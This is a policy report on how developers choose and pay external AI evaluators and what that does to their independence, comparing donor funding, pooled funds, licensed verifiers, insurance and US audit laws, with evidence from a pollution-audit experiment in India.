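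Reputation can deter lenient evaluations only if they come to light. This is fairly likely for safeguards on a public product, because many users will try to break them soon after release. It is much less likely for a catastrophic risk, where even a careless "low risk" verdict will usually seem correct because the disaster was improbable anyway. Outsiders also have few ways to check a verdict on a model that only the developer's staff use. Detailed reports would help, because readers could judge how hard the evaluator looked without waiting for an accident. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for evaluations to disclose the system tested, the tools and resources available, and the methods used to draw out its abilities.

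Someone with influence over the developer must also care whether the evaluator is strict. If regulators or large customers give less weight to reports from lenient evaluators, a developer gains by hiring a strict one. If they accept any outside report, a reputation for being easy to work with may bring an evaluator more business than one for rigour. The evaluator must also be able to afford to lose the developer as a client.

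Using several evaluators helps only if their work overlaps. The Frontier Model Forum is right that agreement between independent parties using different methods strengthens confidence in a result. But OpenAI expects assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. If only one of them examines a given safeguard, no other evaluator can contradict its report. Even if their work overlaps, evaluators who all hope to be invited back may be lenient in the same ways. Comparing results from different methods can expose technical errors, but it does not remove this shared incentive. Someone other than the developer would need to choose at least one of the evaluators.

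Finally, evaluators must be free to publish bad news. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October 2026, weeks after endorsing editorial independence. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it does not seek approval rights over the full text of reports. METR can now publish its findings on Anthropic without approval, but SecureBio, which is at an earlier stage of its work with the company, still needs permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after SecureBio's current review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to keep Anthropic happy while writing it.

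## The case for evaluators who take no money from developers

METR refuses fees from developers. Donations pay for nearly all its work, so a developer that dislikes a report can't cut METR's budget, and METR can turn down an assessment offered on poor terms without losing revenue. But critics have asked whether METR's donors are as independent of AI companies as METR is.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

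METR refuses payment from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, also cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Without this rule, a developer's chief executive could personally donate money that METR would refuse from the company.

METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. These include tests of new models, reviews of developers' own risk reports, and a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. CNBC (2026) reports that METR also took no payment from OpenAI for helping investigate the Hugging Face attack.

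In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, links METR's policy of refusing fees from developers to the kind of work it does. Part of METR's role is to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the developers trained the models. METR therefore has to compete with frontier developers for staff. Refusing fees makes its judgements more credible, but it also means donors have to fund salaries that can compete with those at some of the richest companies in the world.

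METR does accept free use of developers' products in the form of tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for use. A developer that wants METR to test its model can reasonably cover the cost of running the test. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which is closer to a gift because METR would otherwise have to buy them. METR calls the tokens "significant" but doesn't give their value, so readers can't tell how much losing them would hurt its budget. METR also needs developers to give it access, which donors can't arrange.

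### Who funds METR

METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. METR also receives money from funds that pool gifts from several donors, such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

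This is a varied list, and METR could probably survive the loss of most of these donors. But it doesn't say how much each one gives, so readers can't tell whether it relies heavily on one or two.

METR's funding grew quickly in 2026. METR's *Updates* lists commitments of around $71 million over the six months to mid-August, to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and research on what AI agents can do by themselves. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The new figure is more than five times as large, but it counts pledges that donors may pay over several years, so METR's annual spending may grow much less.

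### Apollo Research's case for charging

Some specialist evaluators think they should be paid for their work. Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries in which assessors earn a living from assessment. It allows that other ways of funding the work may become promising once the field has matured.

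Apollo Research has rules to limit conflicts of interest. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo Research also turns down grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This last rule still allows market-rate fees, which pay for specific work, but excludes general grants because they could buy goodwill without anyone having to say so.

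These rules deal well with bribes and favours but less well with repeat business. They set no limit on the share of income that can come from one developer, so an evaluator could follow them all and still have a client it can't afford to lose. METR's policy deals with this problem directly, but more organisations can copy Apollo Research's approach, because a new evaluator can win a contract long before it has a donor base like METR's.

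### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group for evaluators, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on all frontier AI companies to let embedded evaluators assess their models, their training and safeguards, and any serious incidents. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

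Its first condition is that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They should have full editorial control and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them. Evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies and should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

The letter also asks each company to embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. Evaluators should be free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. They should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had, and the terms of the evaluation.

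Because the condition on commercial business covers only "other" business, an evaluator may charge a developer for the evaluation itself, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result and the two have no other significant dealings. The letter's conditions are therefore less strict than METR's own, and Apollo Research's rules on pay would meet them. A ban on all payment would have left companies with fewer organisations to choose from, making it harder to embed several with different expertise.

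The lower standard also suits the evaluators who proposed it. The AI Evaluator Forum represents evaluators, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the organisations that OpenAI engaged in November. This doesn't make the conditions wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at what they leave out. For example, the independence condition sets no specific limit on who may donate to an evaluator.

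### Whether donors bring conflicts of their own

Critics of METR have focused on its donors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made the charge in more detail, and his post on X drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not check whether his claims were true.

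Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds a stake in Anthropic through a foundation. Bass claims that this stake helps to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. If Bass is right, a favourable METR report could raise the value of shares that help to pay for METR's work. Protos cites an estimate by Forbes that the donated shares amount to as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's valuation in May 2026.

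Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but its list is incomplete, and it doesn't identify the donors to the pooled funds that support it. An outsider therefore can't confirm or rule out the last connection Bass draws, between these funders and METR.

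METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This rules out the most direct conflict but doesn't fully address the critics' concern, because an investor may be neither an executive nor an employee. A person with a large holding in Anthropic could apparently donate to METR without breaking the rule on its donations page.

METR is more open about its staff's personal ties. In one report, it disclosed that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that METR worked from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company employees. NPR reports that METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. METR promises to disclose any conflict that it cannot mitigate in a company assessment. Some such ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded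 a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

Even if Bass is right about the money, the conflict is weaker than one created by a fee. The donation could bias the evaluation only if METR's report affected Anthropic's value and METR believed the donor cared more about that than about learning of a danger. METR has also published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems and criticised the company's methodology, which an evaluator trying to protect Anthropic's share price would have had reason to avoid. Still, readers who learn of a donor's stake from a viral post, and not from the report itself, will trust the next report less.

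In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. To show how such ties can add up, he imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has a stake in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job with new shares. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows why a rule about developers' payments is not enough, since the evaluator has several reasons to write a favourable report even though the developer has paid no fee.

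The overlap between organisations may matter more than any one donor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the same people and funders recurring among the forum's twelve members. A METR board member, for instance, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another organisation he discusses, used to advise OpenAI and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman traces much of this network to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has given heavily to AI safety. If several evaluators share donors, colleagues and assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected evaluators.

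These shared assumptions may not favour developers. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have little reason to want a reassuring report, so the evaluators they fund could exaggerate some risks. Donors who own shares in one developer might want its rivals to look worse. Refusing developers' money does not prevent these biases, so donors' interests need to be disclosed too.

### Whether donations can keep pace

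*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. METR's fundraising in 2026 has since shown that a well-known evaluator can raise a great deal very quickly, but not that less famous organisations can do the same or that METR can repeat it. Protos doubles the $71 million to get $142 million a year, which assumes that donors will promise as much every six months.

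The work is also growing. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and several developers release new models every few months. Some tests are also expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether models can exploit them. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and hostile governments bid up the price.

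Anthropic has committed at least $1 billion over five years to its work with Accenture. Spread evenly, this is $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR's donors promised in its best half-year. Anthropic funds the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reports.

### How pooled funding would work

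With pooled funding, developers still pay for evaluations, but through a common fund that chooses the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into a system that now inspects products from cars to medical devices.

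Their proposed AI Assessment Fund would work as follows:

1. Each leading AI company pays in a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. For spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Philanthropists can add to the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and supply the first money.
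2. An independent nonprofit administers the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
3. The fund decides who qualifies as an assessor, based on factors such as experience in red-teaming and good internal security. It also approves evaluation methods, which can change as the technology does.
4. The fund selects an assessor for each company and pays it. The company has no say over the fee and cannot drop an assessor for writing a critical report.
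5. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

Steps 2 and 4 do most to protect independence. A developer can't reward a lenient assessor with another contract, and an assessor that loses one developer's goodwill can still receive work from the fund. Tying payments to capital spending also makes the budget grow as companies build larger systems, while donations may not.

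Companies can free-ride on the fund. One that stays out saves its contribution but still benefits if the others' assessments make the public trust AI more. The percentage formula shares the cost among members, but it doesn't make anyone join. Koivula and Tlaie rely on companies' commitment, and hope that lower insurance premiums and stronger liability laws would later give companies a financial reason to seek assessment. The fund could refuse to assess companies that don't pay, but this would do little to persuade a company that wants to avoid scrutiny. A compulsory levy would be more reliable, but a government would have to impose it.

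Members could also try to pay less by arguing over which data centres count as spending on general-purpose AI. An independent administrator could settle such disputes, but only if companies had agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

Developers would also still share interests if they pooled the money. No single company could punish an assessor, but all of them might prefer cheap, undemanding evaluations, and together they would supply most of the budget. They could press for weak standards or threaten to leave. The early boiler association had some protection against this because it also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could cost it money. The proposed AI fund would not have to pay for a disaster that its assessors missed, so it would need a governing board on which developers' representatives could not outvote everyone else, and a rule that companies could not withdraw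 their contributions after a bad report.

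## The case for taking the choice away from developers

A pooled fund could choose evaluators for its members, but a developer that disliked the fund's choices could leave it. Other proposals would limit the developer's choice through professional supervision, state licences, compulsory insurance or a regulator's orders. Yet several of the best-known schemes would let the developer pick from a list of approved evaluators. Illinois, the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, does not even require the auditor to hold a licence.

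### A supervised audit profession

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping private auditors but supervising them much as the United States supervises financial auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for that purpose after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The paper calls for a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

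The rules on independence get stricter at each of the paper's four assurance levels:

- **Level 1** is an audit of one system over a few weeks or months. The auditor discloses conflicts of interest. The authors loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- **Level 2** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Accredited auditors observe cooling-off periods, disclose the terms of their contract and avoid relying on one client for revenue.
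- **Level 3** involves several accredited auditors over a number of years. The audited company may not pay them, and an oversight body receives their full reports and can inspect their work.
- **Level 4** adds independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, and probably needs government involvement. Levels 3 and 4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

A developer could therefore still choose and pay its auditor at the first two levels, the only ones the authors consider feasible so far. Other safeguards would limit what it gains from doing so. Public registers would list auditors' conflicts of interest, and audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an auditor who accepts easy terms.

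The paper adapts some of these rules to a field with few experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. A lead auditor could not directly hold shares in the company being audited, but other members of the team would only have to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor might then act as a front for a subcontractor who did the real work. It suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, which would at least make one person answerable for them.

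The hardest rule to adapt is the limit on income from one client. The paper treats this income as material when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. But there are not many more than six frontier developers, and an auditor with six clients that paid equal amounts would get about 17% of its fees from each. A firm that charged a developer $1 million for a level 2 audit would need $10 million in total fees to stay within a 10% limit. A large accounting firm could easily meet this limit, but a small specialist might not. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, which would let more specialists in but also let them depend more on each client.

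Even a well-supervised auditor could lose a client by being strict, because the developer could hire a different accredited firm next time. The oversight body could expel a lenient auditor, but it would first have to show that the auditor broke a standard, and the paper says that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits exist yet. The paper also says that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. It calls for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026 but doesn't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best.

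### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check whether developers meet safety outcomes the government sets. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described such a scheme in 2023. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a similar idea from the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning. Legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and fixed rules soon go out of date, so the government would decide what level of safety it wants and competing IVOs would work out how to test for it.

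The developer would typically choose and pay its IVO, and could replace one it found too strict. The government could revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to secure the required outcomes. Under Fathom's scheme, developers can choose whether to take part, and those that do receive partial protection from certain legal claims. Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Fathom's proposal omits this power, so an IVO could punish a developer only by dropping a paying client.

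Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that IVOs would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. Developers, like builders, want as little oversight as possible. Building buyers usually want strict fire rules because they could lose their property in a fire. But some AI customers might be glad that a developer spent less on compliance and more on features, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

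Scholl also doubts that the threat of losing a licence would be enough to offset this. He points out that credit-rating agencies had government certification before the 2008 financial crisis, but their penalties came too late and were too small to threaten their survival. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and they could spare a careless IVO for the same reason.

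Fathom gives the proponents' answer in its statement on the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create federal IVOs. Fathom says the bill holds companies and verifiers to one public standard, lets verifiers improve their methods, and allows the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its work is inadequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes this answer stronger than a general appeal to competition. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives it a good reason to put unwelcome warnings in writing. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to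 check an IVO's findings, which might expose a lenient report before an accident.

But the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could disagree about whether the same model meets that standard, so it would be hard to prove that one had been lenient. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An IVO that was merely careless would risk little beyond its licence and its reputation.

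Scholl notes that assigning IVOs to developers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. He thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. His second claim seems too strong, because a regulator could assign more work to the IVOs whose earlier findings had held up. They would then compete to impress the regulator, though this would work only if the regulator could tell good assessments from bad ones.

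### Compulsory liability insurance

The Institute for Law and AI objects to IVOs for much the same reason as Scholl does. It proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then assess the risks, and an insurer that underestimated them would lose its own money if the developer had to compensate victims.

An insurer would then have reason to find out how safe a developer was before setting the premium. It could hire its own evaluators, or refuse cover until the developer fixed a weakness. The developer would pay for the evaluations through its premiums, but it could not dismiss an evaluator who worked for the insurer. The developer could look for a cheaper insurer, though a lenient one would take on the risk itself. Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers well suited to hiring auditors, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately.

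An insurer's incentive to pay for good tests extends only as far as its own losses. If a policy paid out at most $1 billion, an accident that did $50 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than one that did $1 billion, so the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two risks. Yet safety evaluators worry most about very large accidents. Even without a cap, a large enough accident could bankrupt the insurer, which would also limit its losses.

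Insurance also depends on liability law, because the insurer pays only if the developer is legally responsible. A law that shields developers from claims therefore weakens the insurer's interest in safety. Insurers have little data on AI catastrophes with which to calculate premiums, and some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. If no insurer offered enough cover, the government would have to lower the requirement, provide the insurance itself or stop the developer from operating.

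An insurer also has no obvious reason to publish what it learns. The public could infer something from a low premium, but the premium might be low because the cap is low or the developer has good lawyers, rather than because the model is safe. Outsiders would learn why the insurer accepted the risk only if a law required it to publish its findings.

### Assignment by a regulator and testing by government

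Developers would lose the most control if a regulator chose the evaluator. The regulator could pay the evaluator from taxes or a levy on developers and decide whether to rehire it. A developer could report misconduct or object to a real security risk, but it could not dismiss an evaluator for a critical report. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies and funds run by regulators among the alternatives to having the audited company pay, and say that in some cases even a small levy could pay for many more audits.

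If a regulator chose the evaluators, they would depend on the regulator instead of the developers. A regulator with little technical knowledge might choose badly, and one under political pressure might prefer evaluators who found nothing that would delay a favoured domestic developer. Scholl doubts that technical findings can be kept apart from politics, citing vaccines, which have become a political issue even though they are safe. A regulator could make favouritism easier to spot by publishing how it assigned the work, but officials could still influence which risks evaluators examined.

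The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards assigning evaluators to developers. The Under Secretary could require a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or require "a licensed IVO" to carry one out. This wording could allow the official to choose an IVO other than the developer's usual one, although the bill is not clear on this. If it does, IVOs might be less lenient in ordinary assessments because an evaluator the developer did not choose could be asked for a second opinion.

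A government institute can also run the tests itself, and the developer cannot replace it with a competitor. But the institute has to be large enough to test several companies' models, often at short notice. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially less.

Where testing is voluntary, the developer still decides whether it happens. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, but developers can legally refuse. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The shorter period leaves less time for follow-up tests.

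ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked Trump in September to publish the framework for these reviews. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how the government tests models or handles conflicts of interest.

### State laws on independent audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The rule applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Their first audits are due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

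The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets a developer choose its own auditor. The developer may pay the auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the results. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. This seems to rule out shares, but the Act's definitions leave unclear whether it also covers a large consulting contract. The auditor must have relevant expertise and describe in its report how it managed conflicts of interest. The audit provision sets no cap on an auditor's income from one client, no cooling-off period and no limit on replacing an auditor.

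The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The state might therefore be unable to tell if a developer had redacted too much.

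On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for evaluators but do not require developers to use one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them.

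*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but not a fee that depends on the result. The IVO must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. The EU Code of Practice uses almost the same words but also prohibits financial dependence. SB 813 requires only that the agency consider whether an IVO keeps its financial relationships from affecting its judgement. An IVO could apparently earn most of its income from one developer and still qualify, unless the agency adopts a stricter rule.

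The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers will have an interest in how strict the criteria are. Once designated, IVOs must report every year any funding changes that affect their independence.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an IVO's standards. Under the version Newsom signed, a court may take an audit into account, but the audit does not settle the case. A developer might still hire an IVO to strengthen its defence in a future lawsuit, and would then have some reason to choose one a judge would respect. Connecticut had already created a pilot that spring in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification there would also help a company in court without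 fully protecting it. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, nevertheless calls California's law the first framework of its kind in the nation. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would apply nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it with four other members of the House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

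The bill has two main levels of outside checking. A large frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, with rules on fees and financial interests much like those in Illinois. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company used only internally.

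To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole. This appears stricter than the Illinois rule, which covers only the auditor's ties to the developer it audits. But the bill leaves detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. If an IVO earned all its income from several developers, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether it was independent of the industry.

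The developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill's verification provisions do not restrict it from hiring another. But they make a bad report harder to hide, because the IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the Under Secretary could request the unredacted version. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry and what threatened that independence.

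BillTrack50 notes that the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas including auditing. If Congress passed it in this form, it could stop the Illinois audits before they began.

### The White House Accord

The most recent federal commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The document is one page long, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

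Each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The clause does not specify who chooses or pays the auditor, or define "independent". The auditor's task is to check whether the company's controls work as intended, so weak controls could pass if they worked as the company designed them.

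An independent committee of each company's board would receive the auditor's reports. If the committee also hired the auditor, executives would have less power to replace a strict one, though the committee would still be part of the company. The administration's AI task force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

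Some auditors want firmer rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement's treatment of auditors a "giant loophole". *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This supports Scholl's fear that auditors will compete by doing less. However, Desai's company sells AI assurance services, and strict entry requirements could protect established firms from good new competitors as well as bad ones.

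## Does being chosen and paid by the examined company bias the findings?

The Illinois law bars fees that depend on the result of an audit, but it lets a developer choose its auditor and replace one it dislikes. How much this matters depends on how much auditors change their reports in the hope of another contract. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers took the choice of auditor away from factories and then checked the auditors' readings against fresh measurements. Laboratory experiments and studies of credit ratings help explain why auditors favour their clients. None of this research involved AI evaluators.

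### What a harsh report can cost an evaluator

In an example with invented figures, an evaluator makes a profit of $0.5 million each time a developer hires it. After an ordinary report, the developer hires it again with probability 0.9, and the same probability applies after each later engagement. The evaluator can therefore expect 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/0.1 = 9 further engagements.

Suppose a harsh report cuts the chance of the next contract to 0.5, and the usual 0.9 applies again if the developer comes back. The evaluator can then expect 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5 further engagements, because it has a 0.5 chance of getting the next one and the nine expected to follow it. The harsh report costs the evaluator four expected engagements, or $2 million, even though the fee was fixed and nobody threatened it.

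A lenient report is risky too, because someone may later discover the flaw that the evaluator passed over. If the chance of this is 10%, exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than $20 million to outweigh the $2 million it gains by being lenient. The future work it expects from this developer is worth only $4.5 million, so it would have to lose at least five clients of the same value. If the chance were 5%, it would have to lose at least nine, and there may be fewer than nine frontier developers.

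A harsh report costs the evaluator m × (r − q)/(1 − r), where m is the profit from one engagement, r is the usual chance of another contract, and q is the chance after a harsh report. Lowering the chance from 0.9 to 0.5 costs the evaluator the profit from four engagements, while lowering it only to 0.8 costs the profit from one. If the usual chance is 0.95 and a harsh report cuts it to 0.5, the loss rises to the profit from nine engagements. An evaluator with a long, comfortable relationship with a company therefore has more to lose than one that never expected to return. The same reasoning applies to METR, which takes no fees but needs access to the next model.

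If an outside body assigns the evaluators and ignores whether the developer liked their last report, q equals r, and a harsh report does not reduce an evaluator's chance of another contract. Even a small risk of exposure is then enough to make honesty the better choice. If the body prefers evaluators whose earlier findings have held up, leniency makes another contract less likely. In this example, who awards the next contract matters more than who pays for it. A developer that had to pay a fixed fee to an evaluator it could neither choose nor dismiss would have little influence over that evaluator.

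### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

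The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite apparently strict rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could withdraw it if they filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full audit cost about 40,000, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in field experiments. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

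The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a full audit and a small profit.
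3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also took readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The misreporting was worse for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit and the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. A reading in that band makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

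Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that the system changed auditors' behaviour and did not simply attract more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

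In response, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. This result is less certain than the one on honest reporting. The effect on air pollution alone and the rise in the share of readings within the legal limit were both too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

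### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also doubt that some would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If the colleges checked readings but plants did the hiring, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee was too low to pay for proper measurements. Auditors who received a higher fee without checks could keep the extra money.

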